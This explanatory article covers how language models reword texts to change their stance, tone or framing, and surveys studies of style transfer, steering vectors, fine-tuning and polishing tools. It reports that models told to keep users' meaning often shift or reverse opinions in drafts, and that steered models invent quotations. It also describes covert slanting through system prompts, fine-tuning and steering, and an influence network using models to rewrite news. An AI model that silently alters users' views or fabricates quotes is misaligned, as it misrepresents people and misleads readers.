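# Rewording text with language models to shift its opinion or emotional tone, and what this means for persuasion at scale

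## What does it mean to reword a text toward an opinion or a mood?

Rewording means producing a new version of an existing text, such as by polishing a draft, summarising an article, translating a speech or giving a story a new headline. Editors, translators and press officers have long done this work, and language models now do a good deal of it. A model's version can keep the subject of the original but change its slant or mood, whether the user asked for that change or only for tidier prose.

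A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which words come next, and it writes by repeating such predictions. The text that a person gives it is the prompt, for instance "make this email friendlier" with the email pasted below. Most services built on a model add a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the service's operator writes and the user usually does not see. When the two conflict, the model normally follows the operator's instructions. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, a 2024 account of how the company wants its models to behave, gives the example of a developer who tells the model to act as a maths tutor and not to give full answers. The model should follow that instruction even if a pupil demands the full answer. An operator could also use a system prompt to make a model slant what it writes. In *Our approach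 to the Model Spec*, OpenAI promises never to use system prompts to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. The promise does not cover services that other companies build on its models.

### Stance, tone and framing

Stance is the position a text takes for or against something. *Stance Detection* (Burnham, 2023), a guide for political scientists, defines it as how a person would answer a proposition. This definition requires a proposition, so "I am happy" has no stance until someone names a target.

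Tone is the emotional colour of a text, such as angry, warm or neutral. Researchers often measure it as "sentiment", usually with the labels positive, negative and neutral. Tone is not a reliable guide to stance, though many researchers treated it as one for years. A report on a failed pay negotiation can express anger at both the union and the employer while staying neutral on who should give way. Burnham gives the example of a post celebrating Donald Trump's departure from the White House, which is positive in tone but negative in its stance on Trump. Stance is even harder to infer from expressions of grief. *A Social Media Analysis of Discourse on the Israel--Palestine Conflict on Telegram* (2026) points out that a message mourning dead civilians is negative in tone whichever side the dead came from.

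A text's tone often does not match its stance. Aldayel and Magdy (2020), in *Stance Detection on Social Media*, compared the two in 4,063 tweets already labeled for both. Of the tweets about atheism, 60 percent were positive in tone while 63 percent opposed atheism, presumably because believers were writing warmly about their faith. Of those about climate change, half were negative in tone and 59 percent agreed that it is a real concern. Across all the tweets, the association between tone and stance was 0.12 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). These are short posts on five contested topics, and tone may match stance more closely in other texts, such as product reviews. Still, a model may have changed the stance of political texts even if a study finds that it left their sentiment unchanged.

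Framing is the choice of which facts to include and stress in a text, and how to present them. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, defined the term for communication research, writing that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient", meaning easier to notice and remember. He also argued that what a text leaves out can matter as much as what it includes.

Rewording a text can mean presenting the same fact in a better or worse light, or changing which facts the text stresses. Brugman (2025), in *Equivalence and emphasis frames*, calls the first an equivalence frame and the second an emphasis frame. If nobody is undecided, "two thirds of voters support the policy" and "one third oppose it" are equivalence frames. Describing homelessness as a wrong done to children and describing it as a cost to the emergency services are different emphasis frames.

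Entman retells the best-known test of an equivalence frame, by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. People read that a disease would kill 600 people and chose between two programmes, one with a certain result and one that was a gamble. When the certain programme was described as saving 200 people, 72 percent chose it, but 22 percent did when the same outcome was described as 400 people dying.

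Such versions can differ in more than wording, because the choice of frame also gives listeners information. A speaker who leads with the two thirds in favour probably favours the policy, and listeners can pick that up. Someone checking a reworded text can work out the other version of an equivalence frame by subtraction. An emphasis frame is harder to check because it leaves out a fact that the reader can't recover from the text, even though every sentence that remains may be true.

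### One news item in four versions

In *When AI Rewrites the News*, Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues (2026) had models rewrite real news articles using four prompts. Each prompt asked for either neutral or emotionally intense language, and for either one perspective or at least two, covering all four combinations. The example below uses the same idea but separates the changes further. Its news item, town and street are invented.

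> The city council of Harnley voted 6 to 3 on Tuesday to close Mill Street to cars from 1 May. The city expects the closure to cut traffic noise by a third. Of the street's 60 shop owners, 40 have signed a petition against it.

| What changed | New version (new words in italics) | What happened to the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | A *bitterly divided* Harnley city council voted 6 to 3 on Tuesday to close Mill Street to cars from 1 May. The city expects the closure to cut the *maddening* traffic noise by a third; 40 of the street's 60 shop owners, *furious*, have signed a petition against it. | All remain. The feelings are additions. |
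| Stance | The city council of Harnley *rightly* voted 6 to 3 on Tuesday to close Mill Street to cars from 1 May. The city expects the closure to cut traffic noise by a third, *which matters more than* the petition against it that 40 of the street's 60 shop owners have signed. | All remain. Two judgements are additions. |
| Framing | The city council of Harnley voted on Tuesday to close Mill Street to cars from 1 May. The city expects the closure to cut traffic noise by a third. | The 6 to 3 split and the petition are gone. |
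| Opponent's viewpoint | *Shoppers will no longer be able to drive to* the 60 shops on Mill Street from 1 May, *after* Harnley's city council *overrode* 40 of the owners in a *split* vote on Tuesday. The city *hopes for* less traffic noise. | The size of the noise cut and the exact vote are gone. The shoppers are new, and so is the order of events. |

The angry version takes no side, since the noise is maddening and the shop owners are furious. The version with a changed stance is perfectly calm, and a reader can see at once what has happened to it because "rightly" is sitting there in the first line. The reframed version is the one to worry about. It contains no new word at all, and nobody who had not seen the original could tell that most of the shop owners object. (An equivalence frame would have kept the petition and reported that 20 of the 60 owners did not sign.)

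An opponent's viewpoint retells the original as someone who opposes the people or decision at its centre would. It usually combines the other changes. Here the shoppers and their loss come first, the council's reason is presented as only a hope, and "overrode" implies that the petition reached the council before the vote, which the original leaves open. The version suggests that the closure is a mistake without stating it.

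Real rewrites are messier than this table because asking for one change tends to cause others. When Khatiwada and colleagues asked for neutral language, the models' rewrites also tended to contain fewer direct quotations, which the researchers had not requested. Reviewers called the rewrite of one article misleading because it had dropped an attacker's nationality, and the team later rejected that article.

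Computer scientists have worked on a version of this problem for years under the name "style transfer", which means changing a text's style while keeping its content. *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (Troiano, Velutharambath and Klinger, 2021) lists the three usual tests of success. The new text must show the desired style, keep the original meaning (content preservation), and read as if a person had written it. The survey found that these goals conflict, since systems that kept the meaning tended to change the style very little, and bold changes of style made the text read worse. Today's models write far more fluently than the systems surveyed, which date from 2021 or earlier. But better models do not remove the difficulty with the second test, because somebody still has to decide what counts as content. The Harnley version with the changed stance kept every fact and would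 pass a fact-check, yet no council reporter would accept it as the same report.

### Many slight shifts and the opinion climate

A persuasive essay has one apparent author. Readers can usually tell that the author is trying to persuade them, and they can discount the essay. Slight changes to a great many texts instead affect readers' impression of what other people think.

The opinion climate is the spread of opinions people see around them, from which they judge what most others think. In *The Spiral of Silence* (1974), Noelle-Neumann argued that people constantly make such estimates, and that outside their immediate circle they rely almost entirely on the mass media to make them. The title refers to her further claim that people who feel outnumbered fall silent, which makes their side look even smaller. People's estimates can differ widely. In a 1971 West German survey on whether to recognise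 East Germany, the two camps were about equal in size, but 49 percent of supporters thought most people favoured recognition, compared with only 8 percent of opponents.

Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, imagine a user who drafts a post suggesting that AI "might be a useful tool" for personalising education, then clicks a button to have a language model improve it. The model returns a call to embrace AI and revolutionise education for every student. The user likes the livelier version and publishes it. Nobody has lied, and the user still more or less agrees with the post. But followers now see an enthusiast instead of a mildly positive person, and because the post comes from somebody they know, they have no reason to discount it as propaganda.

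Whether many such edits matter depends on whether they lean the same way. Write x for the opinion a post expressed before the edit and y for the opinion after it, both on a scale from 0 (against) to 100 (in favour). For each post

y = x + b + e

where b is a push common to all the posts and e is an accident of that particular edit, as likely to go up as down. Averaged over n posts, independent accidents shrink in proportion to 1/√n, while b stays exactly where it was. If the accidents typically amount to 15 points and the common push is 2, no reader comparing one post with its draft could detect the push. Over 10,000 posts the accidents average out to about 0.15 of a point and the 2 points remain. That average movement in one direction is the directional shift.

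This arithmetic covers only what people see, not whether anyone changes their mind. Two points on a 100-point scale may well be too little for a reader to notice or care about, and one strong essay shown to the right audience could easily have a larger effect.

### Where the editing model stands

*Stance Drift* (Liu, Bien and colleagues, 2026) cites figures that put writing, including editing, summarising and translating, at more than 40 percent of work-related ChatGPT use between July 2024 and June 2025. In much of that use, the model revises a writer's draft. LinkedIn, the professional network, offered a button for this for more than two years before withdrawing it in 2026. The writer sees the new version and can reject it, which is a safeguard if the writer reads closely, but people who click a button to save time often won't.

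A model can also explain or summarize a text for readers after it has been published. On X, formerly Twitter, a feature called "Explain this post" supplies context for other people's posts, and YouTube has offered video summaries made from transcripts. The original author usually hasn't approved the model's version. Readers can still check it against the original, but summaries are meant to save them that work.

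The last place where rewording can happen is inside a publisher's own production. Khatiwada and colleagues note that newsrooms have experimented with using models to write headlines, summaries and whole draft articles. The publisher chooses the prompt and publishes the result under its own name, and the reader may never have access to an earlier version. Responsibility is at least clear, because readers can complain to an editor.

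One message can pass through several of these positions. Liu and colleagues study a chain in which a model writes out the sender's argument and a second call to the same model identifies the argument's stance for the receiver. Either step can introduce a distortion.

### How to read the size of an effect

Studies of rewording measure either texts or people, and scores from one kind cannot be converted into scores from the other. Tsirtsis and colleagues score posts from 0 to 1 with five automatic classifiers. The scores reflect the classifiers' confidence that a post is in favour, so a post that merely states its side more plainly may score as more extreme. Liu and colleagues use a five-step scale from "Agree strongly" to "Disagree strongly" and count how often a stance stays the same, so their main measure treats a shift from "Agree" to "Agree strongly" as just as much of a failure as a complete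 reversal. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 writers rated their agreement with a political proposition from 0 to 100, wrote a paragraph about it, and then edited a model's paragraph until it reflected their opinion. Then 10,017 readers judged the paragraphs without knowing how each had been produced.

When a study of people reports a shift of 4 points on a scale from 0 to 100, that number is an average. Everyone may have moved by 4 points, or one person in ten may have moved by 40 and the rest not at all. Some studies divide the shift by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the answers spread, to compare results from different scales. If the standard deviation is 20 points, a shift of 4 points is 0.2 standard deviations, which is small by convention.

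Percentage points measure the difference between two shares. If support for a policy rises from 40 to 44 percent, it has risen by 4 percentage points, though the same change can also be reported as a 10 percent increase. In the disease experiment, the gap between 72 and 22 percent is 50 percentage points, far larger than anyone should expect from a reworded news story.

These figures mean little without a control group, people who go through the same procedure without the thing being tested. Comparing people who read a reworded article with people who read nothing measures the combined effect of the article and its rewording, while comparing them with people who read the original measures what the rewording added. Khatiwada and colleagues made the second comparison, with 45 people reading the original article and 45 reading each of the four rewrites. They chose those numbers to give an 80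 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. An experiment of that size can easily miss a small effect, so a shift of a few points may exist even when it finds no difference between two versions.

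## How is a model made to change the slant or tone of a text?

A language model can now reword a text in seconds from a typed instruction, with reasonably good results. In the 2010s no model could reliably follow such an instruction, so researchers built a separate system for each kind of change. The difficulties they met remain today. Two newer methods act on the model instead of the prompt. Fine-tuning changes what the model has learned, and steering changes its internal state while it writes.

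### Swapping marked words

Early style-transfer systems mostly learned from two separate sets of text, such as positive and negative reviews, with no sentence in one set matched to a sentence in the other. They did so because people rarely write matched pairs that say the same thing warmly and coldly. Training on thousands of such pairs would otherwise be the obvious way to teach a program to change tone.

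Li, Jia and colleagues (2018), in *Delete, Retrieve, Generate*, built a system that starts by counting. Every phrase of up to four words gets a score for how typical it is of the positive pile:

score = (times in positive reviews + 1) / (times in negative reviews + 1)

A phrase that appeared 79 times in positive reviews and 3 times in negative ones would score (79 + 1)/(3 + 1) = 20. The researchers set the threshold at 15 for Yelp reviews, so the system would treat this phrase as a marker of positive tone. A word like "chicken" presumably appears about equally often in positive and negative reviews, so it would score near 1 and be treated as content.

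To make "The chicken was delicious" negative, the system deletes "delicious". It then searches the negative reviews for a sentence that resembles "the chicken was" apart from its negative words, and takes those words. This search keeps the replacement sensible, because negative sentences about chicken are more likely to contain "bland" than "rude". A small neural network then combines "the chicken was" and the negative words into a grammatical sentence.

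Human raters counted a rewrite as a success only if it was grammatical, kept the content and had the new tone. Averaged over three collections of text, the best version of the system succeeded on 34 percent of sentences, compared with 12 percent for the best earlier system. Paid workers rewriting by hand succeeded 75 percent of the time on Yelp reviews but only 44 percent on Amazon product reviews, so either the task is hard even for people or raters disagree about what counts as success.

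Swapping words works best where a few words express the opinion, as in a one-line review. It could turn the angry account of the Harnley street closure into a calm one, but it could not produce the reframed version, because that version differs from the original only in what it leaves out.

### Political slant and the three measures

Political slant seldom depends on just one or two words. Prabhumoye, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2018), in *Style Transfer Through Back-Translation*, were the first to make changing it a style transfer task. They used comments on the Facebook posts of 412 members of the US Congress, with 270,000 training sentences for each party. They labelled each sentence with the politician's party, not the commenter's, and filtered out sentences that were not typical of either side. A "Republican" sentence was therefore one that people typically write to Republican politicians,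 which could still include an angry Democrat's complaint to a Republican senator.

Their method relies on an earlier finding that translation tends to keep a sentence's meaning and wash out traces of its author. The system translates the comment into French and turns the French sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. From these numbers, one of two text generators writes a new English sentence. Each generator has learned from one party's comments only. In training, the researchers made this quantity as small as possible:

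L = L_recon + 15 × L_class

L_recon is large when the generator fails to rebuild the original sentence. L_class is large when an automatic classifier does not label the output as the target party's. In the paper's example, the Democratic comment "i thank you, rep. visclosky" becomes the Republican "i'm praying for you sir." The new version keeps the goodwill but drops the thanks and the name.

The researchers scored the results on the three usual tests of style transfer:

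- **Style accuracy** is the share of outputs that a classifier assigns to the wanted side. It was 88 percent. The classifier itself was right about 92 percent of real comments.
- **Content preservation** they left to eleven people, who compared each output with that of an older system. They preferred the new one in 40 percent of cases and the older one in 15 percent. In the other 46 percent they had no preference, sometimes because both were equally bad.
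- **Fluency** averaged 2.87 on a scale from 1 (unreadable) to 4 (perfect).

A method can score high on style accuracy and still lose much of the original wording. Tian, Hu and Yu (2018), in *Structured Content Preservation for Unsupervised Text Style Transfer*, ran the same method on the same comments and measured how much of the wording it kept, using BLEU, which scores the overlap between two texts from 0 to 100. The method scored 7. Their own system, which they penalised for losing nouns, scored 57 and was also slightly better at changing the slant.

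Between two useless extremes, a system has to give up some accuracy in style to preserve more of the content, or the reverse. At one extreme, a system returns its input untouched, which preserves everything and changes nothing. At the other, it fetches a real sentence from a collection of texts in the target style, which is fluent and has the right style but is about something else. When Tian and colleagues compared systems on restaurant reviews, two came close to these extremes. One that fetched ready-made sentences had a style accuracy of 97.9 percent and a BLEU score of 2.6, while one that mostly left the text alone had a style accuracy of 8.1 percent and a BLEU score of 67.4.

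Some of the conflict comes from words that are both a clue to slant and part of the content, such as politicians' names in the comments to Congress. The classifier pushed Tian's system to replace a name like Donald Trump with one from the other party, while the rule about nouns pushed it to keep the name.

Some of it comes from the measurement, since BLEU counts every changed word as a loss, including those meant to change. In *Evaluating Style Transfer for Text*, Mir, Felbo and colleagues (2019) blanked out the style words in both texts before asking people whether the content matched. Agreement between raters rose from 0.17 to 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which is still poor.

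### Can tone change while content stays?

Blanking out the style words assumes that someone can identify them. Prabhumoye and colleagues thought it very hard, "if not impossible", to separate a sentence's sentiment from what the sentence claims. If a customer wrote that the chicken was "delicious" and the rewrite calls it "bland", readers get false information about the food, however well the rewrite preserves the rest of the sentence.

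The objection holds for opinions of things, but it is much weaker for the part of tone that concerns how a speaker treats the listener. "Shut up! the video is starting!" and "Please be quiet, the video will begin shortly" make the same request. A stance, however, is always part of the content, as in the Harnley report, which kept every fact but still favored one side.

Prabhumoye and colleagues proposed judging content preservation by whether the new text serves the same purpose as the old one. Replacing "salad" with "chicken" doesn't matter in a complaint about slow service, but it does in an order. This seems the most useful definition, though it takes a lot of work to apply because someone has to know what each text was for.

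### Instruction by prompt

Large language models made the specialised systems unnecessary. A model predicts each word from the text before it, including the instruction, so a request to write for left-wing readers makes words and arguments typical of left-wing texts more probable throughout. The request also affects which facts the model includes, so prompting can change framing, which word-swapping could not. CopyCop, a Russian influence network, used such instructions to rewrite news, and X gives its model, Grok, written guidelines for explaining posts.

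Models do not always go as far as the prompt asks. *Left, Right, or Center?* (Kennedy, Parker and colleagues, January 2026) tested nine models on the same 1,000 news articles, drawn equally from left, centre and right. Each model summarised each article in about 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), with separate prompts for a faithful summary and for left, centrist and right perspectives. Every prompt included three worked examples. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then labelled each summary as left, centre or right without seeing the prompt.

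| Model | Asked for left, judged left | Asked for centre, judged centre | Asked for right, judged right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 95.3% | 92.4% | 83.4% |
| GPT-5 | 88.8% | 93.6% | 60.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.5% | 97.4% | 61.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 64.4% | 95.2% | 52.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 51.9% | 95.2% | 32.4% |
| Four smaller open models | 11.8 to 72.4% | 89.4 to 93.5% | 6.8 to 17.0% |

Summaries that missed their intended slant nearly always came out centrist rather than slanted the opposite way. Unlike the other models, Grok 4 seldom missed. All nine models were better at producing left-leaning summaries than right-leaning ones.

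Kennedy and colleagues suggest that safety training makes models cautious about taking sides and that Grok's developer restrained it less. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and part of the pattern may come from the judge. In a separate task, in which the models labelled 12,000 articles, all the commercial models, Gemini among them, chose "centre" too often. A judge with this habit will find centrist summaries everywhere. It is a crude instrument in any case, since the most accurate of the nine models matched the existing label on only 48 percent of articles. The gaps between models are safer to rely on, because the same judge scored them all, and a gap like the one between Grok's 83 percent and DeepSeek's 32 is too wide to dismiss. (Gemini was judging its own summaries too, but it did not come out on top.)

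The figures count how many summaries crossed a threshold, not how far past it they went. They also cover only one set of prompts and models from 2025 or earlier. An operator who gets a weakly slanted summary can reword the instruction and try again, but Kennedy's team could not, because it was comparing models on equal terms.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning trains a model further on chosen examples, which changes its parameters, the billions of numbers that hold what it has learned. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes PoliTune, a 2024 project that used fine-tuning to make left-leaning and right-leaning versions of the same model. In the training data, about 5,000 items, one side's answers were preferred over the other's, and training made the model more likely to give the preferred kind.

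A model fine-tuned to have a slant needs no instruction, so there is no prompt for users to discover or a leak to expose. The slant also persists in every conversation. Fine-tuning requires collecting examples and training the model, although methods that adjust only a small set of added parameters need much less computation.

### Steering vectors

A model processes text in a series of stages called layers. At each layer, it holds a list of numbers for every token. These numbers are its internal state. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta released for anyone to download, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each list. Steering changes these numbers as the model writes.

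Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, give a common recipe. The model answers a set of questions while under instruction to show some trait, such as a formal tone, and answers them again under instruction to avoid it. The researcher records the internal states at one layer, averages them for each set of answers, and subtracts:

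v = (mean state with the trait) − (mean state without it)

The result, v, is the steering vector. When the model later writes something else, the researcher adds a multiple of v to each state h at that layer:

new state = h + αv

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes away from the trait.

Suppose that a state had only two numbers and the trait was anger. Two angry texts give (3, 4) and (5, 2), so their mean is (4, 3). Two calm texts give (1, 3) and (1, 1), with a mean of (1, 2). Then

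v = (4, 3) − (1, 2) = (3, 1)

Now the model is rewording a fairly calm text, and its state is h = (2, 2). With α = 0.5 the new state is

(2, 2) + 0.5 × (3, 1) = (3.5, 2.5)

which is close to the angry mean. With α = −0.5 it is (0.5, 1.5), on the far side of the calm mean. With α = 2 it is (8, 4), well beyond anything that the angry texts produced, and a real model pushed that far may write nonsense.

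The second number also changed. If it represents informality, and the angry examples were also more informal, the steered text will become more informal as well as angrier. Subtraction captures every average difference between the two sets of examples, including unintended ones.

Steering requires access to the model's internals. The company that runs a model has this access, and so does anyone who downloads an open model, but a business that pays to use a closed model over the internet normally does not.

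### A partisan direction inside a model

In *The Amplifying Mirror*, published in June, Tam (2026) used 190,491 tweets by sitting members of Congress to look for a direction in Llama 3.1 8B's internal states that separates tweets by political party. Subtracting the mean internal state for one party's tweets from the mean for the other's worked poorly. Given a random Republican tweet and a random Democratic tweet, the resulting direction would rank them correctly 71.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Tam therefore trained a simple classifier on the internal states at each layer and used the direction it learned. At layer 18, this direction would rank 94.5 percent of such pairs correctly.

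Tam then had the model complete 150 sentence openings on contested subjects while pushing its state along this direction by 15 to 30 percent of the state's size. In some cases the stance reversed. The model completed "Medicare for All would" by describing fairer and more effective care after a push to the left, and "a nightmare for taxpayers" after a push to the right. In other cases the position stayed the same but its presentation changed. Both versions of a sentence on repealing Obamacare opposed repeal, but one quoted a Democratic politician and the other cited medical associations.

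The model also invented quotations. Even at the weakest setting, it attributed to Mo Brooks, a Republican congressman, a prediction that taxes would rise by 20 to 30 percent. Tam found no source for it. Such inventions are easy to believe because the people quoted were real and usually on the political side that fit the quotation. Tam's model completed sentences rather than rewording an article, and a source text might keep it closer to the facts. If it did not, the reworded article would mix false quotations with real ones.

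The direction changed the model's answers to some questions that were not openly political. When asked where to move in the United States, the model recommended Austin and Portland when pushed left, and Oklahoma City and Omaha when pushed right. Its advice on cars and home energy did not become partisan.

Tam calls the shifts systematic and predictable, but the printed examples are less consistent. On enlarging the Supreme Court, a cause of the American left, pushing the model to the left produced text in which Barack Obama warned of a "grave threat", while pushing it to the right produced a defence of the idea's legality. Removing the partisan component altogether did not reliably produce neutral text either. It turned a sentence about Bernie Sanders into a plain biography, but the model completed "Medicare for All would" with "be a step back for patient care", a conservative argument. Tam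 offers several possible explanations, including that the model represents partisanship along more than one direction.

Hu and colleagues built separate left and right vectors for economic, diplomatic, civil and social questions in eight open models. In an early layer of Llama 3 8B, the vector for economic equality, which they class as left, was strongly correlated (0.85) with the one for state authority, which they class as right. The correlation was gone in a late layer. A single "left" vector taken from the wrong layer could therefore also make the text somewhat more authoritarian.

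They also asked Mistral 7B about higher taxes on the rich while steering it politically to the right. In most of the steered layers, its most likely next word was negative, but in the last two layers it was "subject", the start of a reply that the question is subjective. This return to neutrality resembles the drift to the centre in Kennedy's summaries, though one example can't show that the cause is the same.

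### Where steering fails

A steering vector that works on average can have no effect on some inputs and shift others in the wrong direction (Braun, 2025, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*), so average results make steering look more reliable than it is.

How well steering works also depends on the trait. Subbiah and colleagues tried 36 style traits in two small models. Formal tone, informal tone and rhetorical questions were among the easiest to produce, and rhyme and screenplay format among the hardest. They suspect that steering suits traits that are spread evenly through a text, which is moderately encouraging for changing tone. But many of the vectors had less effect when the models had to summarise a document or turn it into an email, the tasks closest to rewording. Adding several vectors at once weakened each one further and made the text less coherent.

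Stronger steering does not solve the problem. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviours at strengths from 1 to 20. As strength increased, the trait grew stronger at first and then faded, while the answers' coherence and relevance to the question fell throughout. Steering did slightly better than a simple prompt to the same model on personality traits (90.8 against 87.9 out of 100) but far worse at imitating public figures (51.4 against 89.1), which takes knowledge as well as manner. Relevance, which a reworded text needs in order to keep its subject, averaged 44 with steering and about 80 with prompting. The steering average includes all the trials, so a carefully tuned vector would do better.

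The evidence seems to conflict on how to predict which vectors will work. Bas and Novak found no relation between a vector's success and the distance between examples with and without the trait. Braun, working with 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, found that steering was more reliable when the two groups were better separated. Two differences in method probably explain this. Braun measured separation relative to the spread within each group, which matters because groups with distant means can still overlap badly, and also checked whether the individual examples pointed the same way.

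For most rewording, then, prompting is easier than steering and keeps the text closer to the source. Steering is mainly of interest to people who control the model and want to shift a text's slant or tone without saying so in a prompt.

### Arguing from the other side

A prompt can also ask the model to retell a text from an opposing viewpoint, but this is demanding because the model has to decide who the opponents are and what they care about. Opponents of the Mill Street closure might be shop owners, drivers, or residents who wanted a much larger ban on cars. "Retell this from the right" is hardly clearer. Hu and colleagues mention France's National Front, which is commonly called far right but has supported left-leaning economic policies.

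Some systems produce opposing readings of an article to show readers what it stresses and omits. *NewsLens* (Bose, 2026) describes one that sends the same article to a model several times, each time with a different role. One call separates established facts from contested claims. A "progressive" and a "conservative" analyst each describe the article's framing and list what the article leaves out, and another call looks for propaganda techniques. The last call combines the results into a neutral summary and a list of omissions, including points that both analysts missed.

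The two analysts never see each other's work. Bose argues that a model that has just written one reading will rely on it when writing the next, and that asking for both sides in a single prompt produces a hedged account of each. This fits the observation by Kennedy's team that models drift to the centre, though Bose did not compare the two designs directly.

One test used an article from Republic World, an Indian outlet, about Indian strikes in Kashmir. The progressive analyst objected that it did not mention Pakistani civilian casualties, and the conservative analyst that it left out earlier cross-border incidents. The final list also included the point that nobody had independently verified the casualty figures. All three points could help a reader, who would not have thought of them from the article alone.

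This is weak evidence. Bose ran the system on 15 articles with a very small model and did not test it on readers. Bose scores the difference between the two readings as 1 minus the fraction of all their different words that appear in both. If each reading has 25 different words and they share 5, the score is 1 − 5/45 = 0.89. Two analysts who made the same point in different words would also score high. The score also depends heavily on which model is used. For an Al Jazeera article, it was 0.86 with one model and 0.22 with another.

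The lists of omissions may also be wrong because the system reads only the first 1,500 characters of an article, roughly 250 words, to save computing power. Some of what it reports as missing may appear later in the article.

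## Do models shift opinion and tone when asked only to polish?

Most people who ask a model to polish a draft expect it to leave their opinion unchanged. Researchers who have compared drafts with their polished versions find that the opinion often shifts, but they disagree about the direction. Some find that models favour one side of an argument, while others find that models make texts more neutral.

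### Nine models and 13 topics

Tsirtsis and colleagues gave nine models two jobs. One was to improve tweets from a 2016 collection on six subjects, among them feminism, atheism and Donald Trump. The other was to turn one-sentence arguments on eight subjects, such as gun control and nuclear energy, into posts. Abortion is in both collections, which leaves 13 topics. Eight of the models are open, and the ninth is OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. (The paper first appeared in May 2026 with fewer models, and older press reports describe that version.)

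The system prompt told the models to make posts clear and concise "while keeping the user's voice and meaning". Each job used three wordings of the request. For the tweets, two were for an improved or more polished version, and the third was for a "more engaging" one, which could be read as a request for more enthusiasm.

Five classifiers then scored every text before and after. Each uses an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For each topic, the classifier averages the embeddings of human-written texts in favour and of those against, which gives it two reference points. It scores a new text by which of the two the text resembles more:

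score = e^(f/T) / (e^(f/T) + e^(a/T))

Here f is the text's similarity to the average text in favour, a is its similarity to the average text against, and T sets how sharply the score changes with the difference between f and a. If T is 0.05, a draft with f = 0.60 and a = 0.55 scores 0.73. If polishing raises f to 0.65 and leaves a the same, the score rises to 0.88. The final score is an average of the five classifiers' scores, with more weight for the more accurate classifiers. It classified 90 percent of the human-written arguments and 87 percent of the tweets correctly.

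The shift is y − x, where x is the score before editing and y is the score after. In a tweet that scored 0.704, a user wrote wryly that trying to make the world better apparently made them "ugly", and ended with a feminist hashtag. Llama 3.1 8B rewrote it as a post by a proud advocate of equality who is "unapologetically beautiful". The rewrite scored 0.965, a shift of 0.261.

For their main estimate, Tsirtsis and colleagues averaged these shifts but left out every text that crossed from one side to the other. They counted the crossings separately, and these were mostly in the same direction as the average shift. The table shows the crossing rates for Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, and for GPT-5.6 Luna.

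| Topic | Gemma: in favour, became against | Gemma: against, became in favour | Luna: in favour, became against | Luna: against, became in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 0.4% | 60.8% | 0.9% | 18.8% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 6.4% | 56.7% | 0.6% | 14.9% |
| Gun control | 0.2% | 31.6% | 0.6% | 20.8% |
| Nuclear energy | 0.5% | 27.3% | 1.6% | 10.8% |
| Death penalty | 21.8% | 0.3% | 11.2% | 1.6% |
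| Atheism | 19.3% | 1.3% | 1.5% | 3.6% |
| Donald Trump | 7.9% | 7.7% | 2.7% | 3.6% |

On eight of the 13 topics, all nine models turned opposing texts into supportive ones more often than the reverse. These were the first four topics in the table, plus abortion, legal marijuana, the minimum wage and Hillary Clinton. On the death penalty, all nine more often turned supportive texts into opposing ones. The direction varied by model on cloning, school uniforms and Trump. Luna reversed far fewer texts than Gemma, but it still reversed one in five arguments against gun control, which is a lot for a tool told to keep the user's meaning.

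To test whether models edit texts toward their own opinions, the researchers had each model complete a sentence beginning "Regarding [topic], I believe that" and scored the result in the same way. The correlation between these stated opinions and the shifts was 0.41, so a model's stated opinions account for roughly a sixth of the variation in how it edits (0.41² ≈ 0.17). Someone who audits a model only by asking for its views will therefore miss most of what it does to other people's texts.

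### Why atheism goes the other way

Many of the shifts match American liberal views, moving toward gun control, abortion rights and feminism and away from the death penalty. But Gemma's average shift favoured Trump as well as Clinton, and the shift toward nuclear energy is not typically liberal either. Atheism is the clearest exception. One would expect a secular liberal editor to strengthen atheist posts, but eight of the nine models more often turned them into religious ones.

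The printed examples suggest that models have a simpler habit of making hostile or mocking posts respectful. The atheist tweets among them are attacks on religion. In one, the writer reasoned that miracles are impossible and therefore God is too, and Llama 3.1 8B turned it into a warning against limiting "God's power". Tweets opposing atheism are often warm statements of faith, which fits Aldayel and Magdy's figures showing that most tweets about atheism are positive in tone and most oppose it. A model that tends to make posts warmer will therefore move the average opinion toward religion.

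With Clinton and feminism, the hostility comes mostly from opponents, so the same tendency moves the average toward approval. In one tweet, a user asked whether the country was "so desperate" that it would consider a woman over 60 for president. Qwen3 32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, rewrote this as a post praising her experience, and the score rose from 0.035 to 0.985.

This explanation rests on a handful of examples. It also doesn't cover Luna, which turned religious posts into atheist ones slightly more often than the reverse.

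### Clearer or more opinionated?

A change in score may reflect only plainer wording. One Clinton supporter tweeted a request for her campaign to stop emailing, with a hashtag promising to vote for her anyway. Editing raised the tweet's score from 0.718 to 0.984, though the author already planned to vote for her. Another person joked that they had been asked so often about becoming a vicar that it might actually happen. Editing lowered that tweet's score on atheism from 0.231 to 0.061, though its author opposed atheism no more strongly than before.

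Clearer wording can't explain the whole pattern, however. If a model only made every post clearer, supporters' scores would rise and opponents' scores would fall, and the two changes would cancel out in a balanced collection. Clearer wording also doesn't make an opponent's post read as support. An unbalanced collection doesn't easily explain the reversal rates either, because the researchers calculated them separately for each side.

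A more serious worry is that the classifiers may confuse tone with stance. If the friendlier texts in their human-written training data tend to be in favour, the classifiers will label a friendly rewrite of almost anything as support. Tsirtsis and colleagues showed that reference points from the abortion tweets worked on the abortion arguments and vice versa, with 83 to 84 percent accuracy, but people wrote both collections.

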